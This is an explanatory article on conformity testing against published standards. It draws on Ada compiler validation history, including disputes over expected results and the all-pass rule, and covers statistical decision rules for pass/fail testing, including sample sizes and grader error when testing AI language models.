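# Independent conformity testing against published standards, and how disputes over expected results are settled

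## What conformity testing is and who takes part

Conformity testing checks whether a product meets a published standard. A laboratory runs a fixed set of tests on the product and compares the results with the standard's requirements. Government agencies use these tests to gain confidence that products meet the requirements in a law, regulation or purchase contract.

One such programme began testing compilers for the programming language Ada in 1983. A compiler turns the code a programmer writes into a form a computer can run. The US Department of Defense required a tested compiler for any defence project that used Ada. In 1998 it handed the testing to the private sector, and in 1999 an international standard set out how the testing should continue.

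### A maker disputes a test

In September 1985 the software firm TeleSoft was preparing an Ada compiler for Gould computers to be officially tested on 4 November. Preliminary runs had revealed problems, and TeleSoft objected to seven of the tests. *Assessment of the Ada Validation Process* (Hook and Lehman, 1985) reprints the messages that followed. Hook and Lehman both worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which settled such disputes for the Department of Defense.

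In one dispute, TeleSoft argued that test C35904A was faulty. The test sets limits of 2.0 and 5.0 on values of a certain numeric type, but TeleSoft's compiler stored that type in a form running only from −1.0 to 1.0, so it raised a numeric error as soon as it met the larger limits. John Goodenough, one of the language experts who advised on disputes, agreed with TeleSoft. He found it "rather remarkable" that nobody else had caught the problem, and he wanted the test thoroughly revised.

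TeleSoft was less successful in disputing tests C94004A, B and C. These involve tasks, parts of a program that run alongside the main program and may continue after it finishes. TeleSoft's compiler aborted such tasks as soon as the main program ended, so the step that reports the test's result never ran. TeleSoft cited a note in the Ada reference manual, according to which the language does not define whether these tasks must terminate. Goodenough replied that TeleSoft had misread the note. Because no rule requires the tasks to stop, he said, they continue under the normal rules and a compiler may not abort them. He added that this is useful in embedded systems (computers built into other equipment), where the main program may do nothing while the tasks do all the work, conceptually forever.

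Lehman sent Goodenough's analysis back as the official decision on 2 October, two weeks after the complaint. TeleSoft was right about one test, wrong about three, and partly right about the other three. Two of those last three tests exceeded size limits that the experts were willing to accept, such as a maximum text line of 250 characters where the test writes 360. TeleSoft's compiler already passed the third, but that test did not really check what its writers had intended.

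A published test can be wrong for ordinary reasons. Heatwole, a compiler developer, pointed out that the team behind a later version of the Ada tests had to write them before any compiler implemented the rules being tested. Some of those rules are very subtle, and the team had no reliable compiler to help them catch mistakes.

### The basic terms

The Ada language standard specifies what a compiler must do. A second standard, *Information technology — Programming languages — Ada* (1999), specifies how to check that a compiler does it. It comes from ISO and IEC, the two international bodies that jointly publish most standards of this sort. The final draft, dated June 1999, contains definitions that apply well beyond Ada.

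In that draft, a *standard* is a document based on consensus and approved by a recognised body. Consensus means that no important party maintains its opposition on a substantial issue, so it does not require unanimity. Within a standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. *Conformity assessment* is any procedure, such as testing or inspection, that determines whether a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements.

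The *test suite* is the full set of tests for one standard, together with its documentation. Ada's suite contains both correct and deliberately incorrect programs, because a compiler has to reject bad programs as well as run good ones. For each test, the documentation gives an *expected result*, the outcome that a conforming compiler must produce. The laboratory compares this with the actual result and assigns a *verdict* of pass, fail or not applicable. TeleSoft disputed whether a conforming compiler had to produce the expected result for test C35904A, but it never denied what its own compiler did.

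*Accreditation* is formal recognition by an outside body that a laboratory is competent to carry out specified tests. A *certificate* states that a named version of a product passed the required assessment. A *petition* is a formal request to change or set aside a test, its expected result or a finding based on it (the Ada standard's term is "test issue"). The *adjudicator* is the body that decides petitions.

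### Maker, buyer or third party

Anyone with the test suite can run it, so it matters who ran it. *Conformity Assessment Considerations for Federal Agencies* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses the usual international division. In first-party assessment, the supplier checks its own product. In second-party assessment, someone with an interest in using the product, typically the buyer, checks it. In third-party assessment, the checker is independent of both. A supplier issues a declaration and a third party issues a certification, while the buyer's statement has no special name. ISO/IEC advises against the phrase "self-certification" because it causes confusion.

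Actual programmes combine first-party and third-party checks. Under the Ada standard, the client first runs the suite alone, and the laboratory may ask to see the results. Laboratory staff then watch the entire suite run in person. The client is normally the maker, but a buyer could commission the same test. An officer of the maker also signs a first-party declaration that the maker knows of no intentional deviation from the language standard.

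The programme had earlier relied too heavily on first-party testing by the same company, TeleSoft. Hook and Lehman report that in 1984 TeleSoft obtained an exception under which a laboratory would review results that TeleSoft had produced itself on equivalent machines, and the government would issue a certificate on that basis. TeleSoft then started offering the tests as a service, assuring its client that a certificate would follow. The programme ended this in 1985.

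Greater independence in testing costs money and is not always better. ISO/IEC acknowledges that witnessed testing is expensive and lets the maker of a certified compiler retest closely related versions itself. Carnahan and Phelps advise agencies to choose the degree of independence by weighing the likelihood and consequences of non-conformity against the cost of demonstrating conformity. The factors they list include how well penalties deter makers from selling non-conforming products and how well recalls remove such products from the market. Where both work, a supplier's declaration may well be enough.

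### Five roles and what each controls

Five jobs have to be done in a full testing regime, whether or not five organisations do them.

| Role | What it controls | Who holds it under the 1999 Ada standard |
|---|---|---|
| Body that writes the standard | What the product must do | The international working group for Ada |
| Owner of the test suite | Which tests exist, their expected results, when changes take effect | The Ada Conformity Assessment Authority |
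| Laboratory | Running the tests, recording results, assigning verdicts by published criteria | Independent laboratories with no organisational ties to a compiler maker or seller |
| Accreditation body | Which laboratories count as competent | No separate body named; the Authority may audit each laboratory |
| Adjudicator | Whether a disputed test stands, and how to read an unclear passage for testing purposes | The Authority, with advisory groups where needed |

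The right-hand column shows how many roles one organisation can hold. The Authority owns the tests, rules on complaints about them and audits the laboratories. Those same laboratories designate the Authority and reaffirm their choice every two years. To prevent capture by a single maker, ISO/IEC bars any company that sells Ada compilers from running the Authority. An association of such companies can run it, provided that its procedures do not favour suppliers. The draft has no equivalent barrier against a test suite owner judging its own tests leniently. It relies instead on publicity, since the Authority must keep public lists of withdrawn and modified tests, and any party may raise a technical issue.

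The roles were more separate in 1985. A maintenance organisation looked after the tests, and the Institute for Defense Analyses decided petitions on the advice of a panel of language experts. Several panel members came from firms with their own compilers in the programme, including Digital Equipment and SofTech, where Goodenough worked. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, where the people who know the rules best tend to be building the products. Members usually abstained, according to Hook and Lehman, when they saw a conflict of interest arising from their involvement in a particular compiler, but this depended on each member noticing the conflict.

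### Why the laboratory does not interpret the standard

A laboratory may settle some kinds of issue itself, but if the answer depends on what the language standard means, ISO/IEC reserves the decision for the Authority.

Laboratories are not free to reinterpret a failed test, mainly because results must be uniform. Several laboratories run the same tests, and each must accept the others' certificates. If one laboratory read the note about tasks as TeleSoft did and another read it as Goodenough did, the same compiler would pass at one and fail at the other, and makers would soon learn to choose the laboratory that passed it. Each laboratory also works under contract to a client who wants a pass, so it would come under pressure to reinterpret failed tests if it could. A ruling that withdraws a test also changes the assessment for every later maker.

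Some of these questions are also hard. In August 1985 another maker disputed a test that divides by zero and never uses the answer. The maker argued that a compiler may drop a calculation if the program never uses its result, in which case no error occurs. Brian Wichmann of Britain's National Physical Laboratory thought the test was defensible but wanted it rewritten. Goodenough thought the language rules clearly allowed the compiler to skip the division, which made the test incorrect for any compiler that optimises. A test team on a site visit could not have settled a question on which specialists disagreed.

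Separating testing from adjudication causes delay. The day before the TeleSoft ruling, the laboratory wrote to ask where it was, since the analysis of the preliminary results was already complete. The adjudicator also has to rule from someone else's description of the product, which may leave out important facts. That same September, Westinghouse disputed a test that required a file from an earlier program to still exist when the next one ran. The panel was scornful, and Paul Hilfinger of the University of California asked why anyone would submit "a completely useless system". Lehman then gave the experts a detail he had left out, which was that the compiler's target was a 1750A chip and Westinghouse had simulated a disk in its memory. Several of them changed their minds, and Lehman ruled the test not applicable. Even with the new information, the ruling went against Westinghouse on two related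 tests, which it failed because each of its file-handling packages kept a separate set of files.

### What a certificate claims

Under ISO/IEC rules, an Ada certificate certifies only that "no evidence of non-conformity was found during the certification process". It does not guarantee that the compiler conforms in every respect or is free of defects.

The modest wording is justified. The suite samples the language and cannot try every possible program. The laboratory tests one copy of the compiler, on one configuration, with one group of settings. Some tests are weaker than they look. TeleSoft, for example, passed one without the test checking the intended rule. The public record is also lopsided, because the laboratory reports a failure only to the client. A compiler without a certificate may have failed, or no one may have asked for a test.

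Garlington, who used Ada compilers at Lockheed, complained in an online discussion that he had found "relaxed" language rules in two validated compilers. He asked when a customer outside the defence department should accept a discount from a vendor in return for letting it skip the tests on future versions. One of the people involved in the test suite effectively answered him in another thread, *Re: Ada Core Technologies and Ada95 Standards*, writing that validation shows that the vendor has implemented the whole language without significant gaps and has got the large parts that are tested right. The suite never measured performance, and the same writer was surprised that some people expected validation to guarantee a usable compiler. Broad coverage of the language is worth paying for if a buyer needs to move programs between compilers, but a buyer worried about speed or reliability needs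 other evidence.

### Testing a product and auditing an organisation

The Ada tests cover only the compiler. ISO/IEC expressly excludes the process the maker used to build it. Checking that process would require an audit. Carnahan and Phelps reproduce definitions in which testing determines characteristics of an object according to a procedure, while an audit gathers records and statements of fact and assesses how far they show that requirements are met. Audits typically apply to management systems.

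The Ada regime uses both methods. Laboratories test the compilers, and the Authority may audit the laboratories. Each laboratory must keep a quality manual, maintain records of staff training and review its quality system at least once a year.

Neither testing nor auditing can replace the other. TeleSoft might have had impeccable written procedures and still produced a compiler that killed running tasks, and the way to find out was to run a program. A buyer can learn little from a pass about next year's version or about whether the maker would admit a defect, because both depend on how the organisation behaves. Disputes also differ, because a maker can challenge an expected test result by citing a clause in the standard, as TeleSoft did, while an audit finding usually rests on a judgement about whether the records are good enough, often with no single correct output to compare them with.

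Proposals for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them) tend to combine tests of the model with audits of the company that built it, sometimes using the word "audit" for both. A right to challenge an expected result applies directly only to the tests.

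## How a written requirement becomes a test with an expected result

Committees write standards in prose, which has to be converted into programs that a laboratory can run. The software company SofTech began this work for Ada in 1979, under a contract with the US defence research agency. SofTech's *Ada Compiler Validation Capability* (1979) sets out the plan.

SofTech intended to write a guide to the Ada manual, with an entry for each subsection. Each entry would record what the rules imply, which mistakes a compiler must catch before a program runs, and which errors can arise while it runs. It would then list the *test objectives*, the points that tests had to check. Where an implication depended on statements in separate parts of the manual, SofTech planned to write down the reasoning.

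Some of these implications are easy to miss. For example, a slice is a stretch of an array (a numbered row of values). A program may assign to an empty slice even if the slice's bounds lie outside the array, because no rule requires them to fit inside it. If a compiler writer adds the obvious check on the bounds, the compiler no longer conforms to the standard.

### A program the compiler must accept

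Test CXH3001 belongs to an optional part of the language that deals with safety and security. The software project midipix (2015) published the test's full text with the source code of the GCC compilers.

Section H.3.1 of the Ada manual contains the requirement, which concerns an instruction called pragma Reviewable. A programmer puts it in a program to get evidence for a safety review. The compiler must then list, among other things, the machine instructions it generated, where it stores each piece of data, and which variables the program might read before giving them a value.

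The test has a much narrower objective, which is to check that the compiler accepts the pragma when it appears at the top of a program and applies to the whole program. The test input is a short program that begins with the pragma and then uses roughly one of each construct in the language, in case turning on the pragma has disabled another feature. The expected result is that the program compiles, runs and reports a pass. Under the written pass criterion, a compiler fails if it rejects the pragma, but the form and contents of the listing do not affect the result.

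A compiler could therefore print an empty listing and still pass. This is a large gap, because the pragma exists to produce the listing. But a running program cannot easily check what the compiler printed, and checking by hand would require someone who can read machine code. The test's header does at least document the gap.

The header also records two repairs in August 1999. The program deliberately reads a variable that has no value yet, because the pragma is supposed to flag such reads. But the test's result depended on whatever the variable happened to contain, so two conforming compilers could have received different verdicts. A maintainer removed this dependence on 27 August and had to correct that change three days later. The program now sets the variable to true regardless of the outcome of the read.

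### A program the compiler must reject

Many of the suite's incorrect programs break legality rules. *AA 1.1*, part of an annotated edition of the Ada manual, defines these as the rules that a compiler enforces at compile time. Errors during a run are separate and always involve exceptions, which are named error conditions that a program can handle. For example, dividing by zero raises an exception but doesn't break a legality rule.

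One legality rule is that a raise statement, which triggers an exception, must name an exception. To test it, a writer could write a program that is correct except for one raise statement that names an integer variable, and mark that line with the comment ERROR. The expected result is an error message, so a compiler that accepts the line fails the test.

One such test came from a bug report in 2015. An Ada user found that GNAT, the Ada compiler in the GCC family, accepted a program that broke a rule in section 7.3 of the manual. The user suggested a must-reject test to Brukardt (2015), who maintains the suite. Brukardt thought he had checked all the newer rules in that section, but found that he had missed this one. The suite now tests it.

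These tests are harder to grade than they look. Robert Eachus, a participant in online discussions of Ada, wrote that compilers had to find every error and diagnose it correctly. Robert Dewar, a GNAT developer, replied in *Aeonix Ada 95* (1997) that the diagnosis need not be correct. Even the location of an error can be debatable. Dewar (2001) explained that a test may mark the error at the definition of a name, while GNAT reports it where the name is used.

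In the mailing-list thread *ACATS B tests* (2001), GCC developers considered a shortcut for the Ada suite, now called ACATS, in which a program would only look for at least one error message for each marked line. Laurent Guerby (2001), who was adding the suite to GCC, thought this would not work for at least half of the tests. Dewar said a formal run often took an expert several days of manual work.

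### The six classes of test

The Ada Validation Facility's *Ada Compiler Validation Summary Report* (1989), on a compiler called IntegrAda, describes six classes of test. The first letter of a test's name gives its class.

| Class | What the program contains | What counted as a pass in 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Legal constructs whose effect a running program cannot verify | It compiles without errors and reports a pass |
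| B | Illegal constructs | The compiler detects every one |
| C | Legal code that checks its own behaviour | It runs and reports a pass |
| D | Code that strains the compiler's capacity | It runs and reports a pass; if it exceeds the capacity, the test does not apply |
| E | Features that the standard leaves optional or ambiguous | It reports a pass, or the compiler rejects it for an allowable reason |
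| L | Separately compiled parts that form an incomplete or illegal program | An error stops the program before it starts |

The rest of the name refers to a section of the manual, so TeleSoft's disputed test C35904A is a class C test for section 3.5.9. The classes differ greatly in size. *ACATS legal status cleared by FSF* (Guerby, 2001) gives a rough count of more than 2,200 tests in class C, 75 in A, 26 in L, 11 in E and 4 in D. It omits class B because Guerby did not plan to run those tests. Eachus estimated that class B had about 1,000 tests in the suite's first generation and believed that compiler makers spent most of their validation effort on them.

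Class C tests are *self-checking*, meaning that the program compares its own results with the expected ones, so nobody at the laboratory has to interpret the output. CXH3001, for example, signals a task, waits for it to finish, and reports a failure if any of three values is wrong. ISO/IEC requires self-checking as far as possible for every program that a compiler must accept.

The tests share a package, Report, that prints the outcome. It also contains functions that return the value they are given in a way an optimising compiler cannot predict. Without them, a compiler might work out the answer in advance and drop the operation under test, much as Goodenough found with the division by zero. The laboratory tests Report first and does not go ahead with the validation if Report does not work.

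### One objective and a cited clause

ISO/IEC recommends that each test have a single objective and include comments that cite the relevant clauses of the language standard and state any assumptions.

SofTech had considered writing a small number of large tests instead, each of which could fail for many reasons. But it wanted a validation to reveal as many points of non-conformity as possible, partly because a buyer might sensibly use a compiler with minor faults while the maker corrected them. When a large test fails, the buyer learns little about how serious the fault is. Giving each test a single objective also limits the damage if a test turns out to be wrong, since withdrawing it removes only one check from the suite.

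A maker whose product fails a test can read the cited clause, check whether it requires the result the test's writer expected, and dispute that result if it does not. An ISO/IEC technical report, excerpted by the standards seller technickenormy.cz, advises that each verdict refer both to the purpose of the test and to the requirements of the standard. A product can fail a test by breaking a requirement unrelated to the test's purpose. For example, a compiler that handles the pragma correctly but mishandles tasks could fail CXH3001, because the test program happens to use a task. To reduce such failures, ISO/IEC advises test writers to build each test from the simplest constructs that will do.

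Class B tests fit poorly with the advice to give each test a single objective. According to Dewar, many contain dozens of errors because their writers went through the manual sentence by sentence and aimed at borderline cases. He guessed that they amount to some 50,000 separate checks. A compiler that stops after too many errors never reaches the later ones, so developers have to split the files.

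SofTech also had a stricter principle for test design, that passing a test should make particular compiler errors impossible or at least very unlikely. A validated compiler has by definition passed every test, so a test that rules out no errors adds little to the value of validation.

### Four sources of an expected result

Most expected results in the Ada suite come from the text of the standard. The test's writer reads the rule, works out what a conforming compiler must do, and writes that into the test as the expected result, subject to the adjudicator. The result can be wrong if the writer misreads the rule or overlooks another one that applies, as with TeleSoft's numeric test. The Ada Validation Facility lists three ways for a test to be incorrect: its objective is invalid, it does not meet its objective, or its own code breaks the language rules.

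Test CXH1001, in the copy that midipix published, misses part of its objective. It is meant to check that variables without an initial value receive a predictable one, including variables that the program creates as it runs. For one type of number, the code fetches the newly created value but then compares a different, global variable with the expected result. A compiler could set the new number wrongly and still pass that check. The test's writer may have reasoned correctly from the standard and made the mistake when turning that reasoning into code.

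*Known-answer values* suit standards that leave exactly one correct output. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology uses them to test implementations of cryptographic algorithms. The tester supplies a fixed key and message and compares the product's output bit by bit with a precalculated answer. The institute sets the answer, but anyone can repeat the calculation from the published algorithm, so disputes over a value are easy to settle. The answer can still be wrong because of a faulty program or careless copying. A match covers only the listed inputs, and a product could pass by storing the published answers, so testers can use freshly generated values to guard against stored answers. Few compiler rules can be tested this way, because few reduce to a calculation.

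A *reference implementation* is a product whose output the testers treat as correct, so its maker sets the expected result, perhaps unintentionally. Compiler developers often do something similar with their own tests. Richard Kenner (2004), in *Ada policy*, describes GCC tests that print output for comparison with a "known-good file". This makes changes easy to notice, but it also makes irrelevant details, such as the wording of an error message, part of the expected result. Dewar noted that fixing one part of a compiler often changes messages elsewhere, usually for the better, and that few people in the world can judge whether a given change is legitimate.

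Worse, a bug in the reference product can become a requirement. With the 2015 GNAT bug, the suite had no test for the rule that GNAT failed to enforce, and a test of a different rule contained code that broke the untested rule. That test expected compilers to accept the code, so a compiler that followed the manual would have failed. Brukardt thought this had probably happened in part because someone had used GNAT to check the test.

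The last source is *agreement among existing products*. If every compiler does the same thing, testers may take that as the right answer, which lets the makers collectively control the result. In 2001 Guerby proposed dropping some tests from GCC's copy of the suite. Those tests required compilation to be organised as the manual had first suggested, whereas GNAT and modern commercial compilers followed a newer reading of the text. The newer reading may well have been right, but agreement among compilers is poor evidence for it, because makers copy each other and tend to neglect the same obscure rules.

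Comparing products works better for finding questions. *The DoD Ada validation suite (interesting paper)* (Jacky, 1988) quotes Dale Worley, who kept finding differences between validated compilers. He then checked the manual and found that one compiler or the other had departed from it.

### What the standard leaves open

Deriving a result from the text works only if the text settles the matter, and often it does not.

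Some features in a standard are optional. Every Ada compiler must support the core language, for example, but the specialised annexes apply only if its maker claims to support them. The tests CXH3001 and CXH1001 apply only to compilers seeking validation for the safety and security annex. A test for an optional feature must therefore state when its expected result applies.

Other behaviour is *implementation-defined*, meaning that the standard lets each maker choose. The 1983 Ada manual (copy at datamuseum.dk) defines the meaning of a program with permitted variations as the whole range of possible effects, and a compiler may produce any of them. The correct expected result is therefore a set of outcomes. For example, IntegrAda rounds numbers away from zero when it converts them to integers, but the language did not define the rounding method at the time. IntegrAda also evaluates the whole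 expression before checking that the types are compatible when it assigns to a one-dimensional array, but not when it assigns to a two-dimensional one. Both orders are allowed, so a test that required either would be wrong.

Test writers deal with some of this by leaving blanks for values such as the largest integer. The maker supplies the values, and the laboratory inserts them before the run. The test CXH1001 takes the predicted starting values of variables from such a list. The maker helps set the expected result for its own product, which is acceptable here because the standard lets the maker choose these values.

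Omissions in the standard are more awkward. The 1983 standard put no limit on how deeply a program may nest blocks of code, and IntegrAda rejected a program that nested them 65 deep. The laboratory could not fail IntegrAda for this, because the standard did not require any particular capacity. TeleSoft made a similar argument about tasks that outlive the main program and lost, because the general rules about tasks still applied. When the standard doesn't address a case, someone has to read the surrounding text to find out whether a broader rule applies or the maker is free to choose.

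Sometimes the text allows two readings. SofTech planned some tests to record which reading each compiler followed. One concerned a four-bit type for the numbers 0 to 15, where the bits 1000 could stand for eight or zero. The results would be used to warn users and to help the committee improve the manual. By 2000, the working papers that resolve unclear passages could include notes on tests, according to AdaIC (2000), an information service for Ada.

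Requirements that call for judgement leave the most room for dispute. Class E includes tests that may need a person to inspect the output, with special grading criteria written into the test. Under a looser ISO/IEC rule, a maker can extend a certificate to similar computers if the laboratory and the Authority do not find the claim of compatibility unreasonable, "applying the general perception of the computer market". Two honest laboratories could easily disagree about whether a claim is unreasonable. Proposals to let AI models grade other models have the same problem.

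### Coverage

*Coverage* is the share of a standard's requirements that the tests check. ISO/IEC recommends that a test suite cover all aspects of the language, but also that it not be too large or cost too much to run. These are sensible goals, but no suite for a language as large as Ada can fully meet both.

According to Jacky, Goodenough wrote in 1986 that the Ada compiler test suite contained 2,400 programs and needed about 1,400 more just to cover all aspects of the language adequately. Buyers were already relying on certificates by then. Ten years later, in *Ada Core Technologies and Ada95 Standards*, Dewar (1996) still considered the suite not truly comprehensive, though he thought it by far the most comprehensive for any programming language. GNAT's developers had a larger collection, built up from past bugs. Adding tests for every known bug in every compiler would have made the official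 suite unmanageable.

SofTech accepted from the start that its tests would miss errors, and proposed not testing for errors that were unlikely in practice or had little effect. It suggested judging a suite by the number and importance of the faults later found in validated compilers. That is a better measure than the number of tests, but it is available only after the compilers have been certified.

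Counting covered clauses can also mislead. According to Brukardt, the suite comes with a document that maps its newer tests to paragraphs of the manual. Such a map shows which paragraphs have no test, but not how thoroughly each test checks its paragraph. For example, CXH3001 counts towards the section on pragma Reviewable, but a compiler can pass it without producing a useful listing.

ISO/IEC therefore recommends that the documentation list the language features the suite does not cover. Without this list, a buyer cannot tell from a certificate whether a feature passed its tests or had none. Maintainers can also use the list to decide what to work on next. However, this is only a recommendation, and maintainers can list only the gaps they know about; Brukardt did not know about his until a user encountered it.

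### When an expected result is sound

An expected result is sound if another competent reader could derive it using only the standard, any published interpretations, and the test with its stated assumptions. The reader should not need a particular compiler or a private explanation from the test's writer. Known-answer values usually meet this condition. A result taken from a reference product or from agreement among products meets it only after someone has derived the result independently.

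Competent readers sometimes disagree, as Wichmann and Goodenough did over the division by zero. If one reader has overlooked a rule, pointing to the clause should settle the matter. If both have read everything relevant and still disagree, the text does not yet support a single expected result. A test that accepts only one result then adds a requirement to the standard, and the product should not fail for missing it until the body responsible for the standard has decided the question.

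## How test results are turned into a pass or a fail

At the end of a run, the laboratory must combine the verdicts on individual tests into one. The Ada programme used the strictest rule available, the *all-pass rule*. Under the ISO/IEC procedure, a compiler succeeds only if every test shows conformity. One failure in the core language means no certificate, unless the Authority rules otherwise in a dispute. According to the ISO (1999) catalogue entry, a 2026 review confirmed the standard, so the rule is still current.

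### The Verdix compiler

On 16 November 1985 a team tested an Ada compiler at the offices of its maker, Verdix Corporation, in Aloha, Oregon. The run took about ten hours. The Ada Validation Facility reported these verdicts:

| Verdict | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| Passed | 1,865 |
| Failed | 0 |
| Inapplicable | 231 |
| Withdrawn | 66 |
| Total | 2,162 |

The Verdix compiler passed 86% of the tests in the suite, including every test that counted. Of the 231 inapplicable tests, 221 used numbers with more digits of precision than the compiler offered or the language standard required. The team did not run the 66 withdrawn tests.

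The zero failures in the table were expected, because Verdix had already sent in the results of its own run and the facility had checked that the compiler passed every applicable test. Under the all-pass rule, every certified compiler shows zero failures, so a buyer can't use that number to choose between two of them. The list of inapplicable tests is more useful because it shows which optional features a compiler lacks.

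The facility also had a category, "anomalous", for unexpected results that officials judged allowable in the circumstances. They didn't need it for Verdix.

### Why the wrong tests had to go

The facility gave a reason for each of the 66 withdrawals. Nine tests required the compiler to reject legal programs, so a compiler that follows the standard fails them. The objective of test CA1011A was backwards, and C93007B checked for the wrong exception.

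If any one of these tests had stayed in the suite, no correct compiler could have earned a certificate, even if the other 2,161 tests were right. A correct compiler would have failed the test that demanded the wrong result, and only a compiler that shared the test writer's mistake would have passed.

Other faulty tests, including C35904A, which TeleSoft disputed, penalised only some correct compilers. Twenty-five tests set the range of acceptable numeric results too narrowly, so a compiler could calculate within the standard's limits and still fail. Three more depended on an error that an optimising compiler is allowed to avoid, the same kind of fault Goodenough found in the division by zero.

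Some of the 66 withdrawn tests may have been correct. The programme withdrew four of them because it could not quickly settle a question about the language. Withdrawing a doubtful test may let a non-conforming compiler pass, but keeping it may cause a conforming one to fail. The programme preferred to decide doubtful cases in the maker's favour.

A year later the Ada Validation Facility tested another Verdix compiler with a newer version of the suite. Of the 2,399 tests, 19 had been withdrawn, or 0.8% compared with 3.1% in 1985, and the compiler again failed none of the rest. The drop suggests that the maintainers had been repairing the suite, although both figures count only the faults that someone had noticed. If the 19 withdrawn tests had still counted, they would have been far more than enough to block a correct compiler.

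### Measurements and guard bands

Most Ada tests have a yes-or-no answer, but many other products have to meet a numerical limit. Because no measurement is exact, the laboratory needs a *decision rule*, fixed in advance, that accounts for possible measurement error. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), which accredits British laboratories, explains how to write one in *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024).

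A product's true value has to meet the *tolerance limit*. The laboratory knows only the measured value, and the *measurement uncertainty* describes how far the true value might plausibly be from it. The laboratory can therefore pass a product that breaks the limit (*false acceptance*), which harms the buyer, or fail one that meets it (*false rejection*), which harms the maker.

The simplest approach is to pass any product that measures within the tolerance limit. But a product that measures exactly at the limit has about a 50% chance of being outside it. UKAS permits this approach only with a cap on the measurement uncertainty, because without one a pass can be almost no evidence that the product conforms. In one of its examples, a product measures 0.5 against a tolerance of plus or minus 1, but because the standard uncertainty is 10, the chance that it conforms is only 8%.

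A *guard band* is a safety margin between the tolerance limit and the highest measurement that passes. For an upper limit, the formula is:

A = T − k × u

Here T is the tolerance limit, and A is the highest measured value the laboratory will accept. The standard uncertainty u is the standard deviation of the measurement error. The factor k depends on how much risk of false acceptance the parties will tolerate. If the errors follow a bell curve, k is 1.28 for a 10% risk, 1.64 for 5% and 3.09 for 0.1%.

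UKAS illustrates the formula with a machine that shreds branches up to 50 mm thick. The owner measures each branch with a calliper whose standard uncertainty is 5 mm, and accepts a 10% risk of feeding in an oversized branch. The highest acceptable measurement is therefore 50 − 1.28 × 5 = 43.6 mm.

This caution leads the owner to reject some branches that would fit. For example, the owner rejects a branch that measures 45 mm, although it has an 84% chance of fitting. Measuring more accurately often helps more than using a more sophisticated rule. A calliper with an uncertainty of 1 mm would raise the acceptance limit to 48.7 mm at the same 10% risk, so the owner could shred more branches.

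A guard band can also protect the person being tested. UKAS gives the example of a radar gun with a relative uncertainty of 2% and a speed limit of 100 km/h. If the police want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, they should prosecute only at a measured speed of about 107 km/h or more. Someone has to decide who gets the benefit of the doubt, because that can't be determined by statistics.

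Some rules allow a third result besides pass and fail. UKAS describes a rule for electronic components under which the tester accepts those with at least a 95% chance of conforming, rejects those with a 90% chance or less, and sets the rest aside as "undetermined".

Some tests depend on a person's judgement, such as classifying a smell or the fading of a textile. A laboratory cannot meaningfully calculate a measurement uncertainty for a result such as "moderate", but it can check how often the examiner is right. In one UKAS example, the examiner must show at least 99.5% reliability in a daily proficiency test. Whether that is reliable enough depends on how many judgements go into the verdict.

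### Products whose output varies

An AI language model may answer the same question differently on two runs, whereas a compiler normally does the same thing each time it processes the same program. A single pass is therefore weak evidence that a language model meets a requirement. The requirement has to specify a rate, for example that the system fails on fewer than 1% of requests of a stated kind.

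Suppose the laboratory allows no failures at all. A system with a true failure rate of exactly 1% gets through one trial with probability 0.99, and through n independent trials with probability 0.99^n. The laboratory wants this to be at most 5%:

0.99^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

So it needs 299 trials. Here, "95% confidence" means that a system that fails 1% of the time or more would pass at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that a system that passed has a 95% chance of being good enough, since that also depends on how many of the systems tested are bad.

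The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, a condition that is easy to violate by mistake. If the 299 requests are 23 requests, each reworded 13 times, and the system either handles all 13 versions of a request or fails them all, the laboratory has only 23 independent trials. A system with a 1% failure rate would then pass 79% of the time (0.99^23). Running one request 299 times would be even worse, because it would test only that request.

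The laboratory must also draw the requests at random from the kind of use the claim covers, test one unchanged version, and grade every output correctly. It must fix the number of trials beforehand and not let the maker repeat the test until the system passes. A system with a 1% failure rate has only a 5% chance of passing a single attempt, but about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts.

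Even if all of this holds, the test can fail good systems. A system with a true failure rate of 0.2%, one-fifth of the allowed rate, passes with probability 0.998^299, or about 55%.

The laboratory can fix this by running more trials and allowing a few failures. Each row of the table below uses the smallest number of trials that gives a system that fails 1% of the time at most a 5% chance of passing. The last column accounts for a grader that makes mistakes.

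| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance that a 0.2% system passes | Same, if the grader wrongly fails 1% of acceptable outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 55% | 2.7% |
| 1 | 473 | 76% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 773 | 93% | 1.7% |

### What a small grading error does

The 2.7% in the first row is the chance of passing all 299 trials. To pass one trial, the system must produce an acceptable output (probability 0.998) and the grader must mark it as acceptable (probability 0.99). The chance of both is 0.998 × 0.99 = 0.98802, and 0.98802^299 is about 0.027. This assumes that the grader's mistakes are independent of each other and that the grader catches every real failure.

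Over 299 outputs, a grader that wrongly fails 1% of acceptable ones cuts a good system's chance of passing from 55% to about 3%. A perfect system would have only a 5% chance. Even the examiner who is 99.5% reliable would fail a perfect system 78% of the time if all the mistakes were wrongful failures.

More trials make this worse, as the last column shows. The system's true failure rate is 0.2%, but the laboratory records a rate of about 1.2%, which is over the limit, so a larger sample makes the laboratory more confident in the wrong result.

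A wrong expected result in a fixed test does more harm than a careless grader. A grader who errs at random may grade the same answer correctly on the next run, but if 3 of 299 tests have the wrong expected result, a correct system fails those 3 every time. Researchers have found such errors in widely used AI benchmarks, at rates well above zero.

Checking the recorded failures by hand helps a lot and takes little time. In the 299-trial example, the laboratory would record between three and four failures on average, few enough for one person to check in one sitting. About five in six of them would be the grader's mistakes.

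A laboratory that rechecks only failures will miss wrongful passes. If the grader overlooks half of all real failures, a system with a 1% failure rate passes 22% of the time instead of 5%. Brukardt found both wrongful passes and wrongful failures when he built automatic grading tools for the Ada suite. In 2018 he reported that an earlier set-up had marked four tests as passed for the Janus/Ada compiler when the compiler had failed them. Two of the four had hidden real bugs. His own tool failed some results that a human would have accepted as close enough, because it did not read the error messages and was strict about their location. He therefore warned that a failure in an automatic run does not mean a compiler would fail a formal assessment.

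### Correcting for the grader

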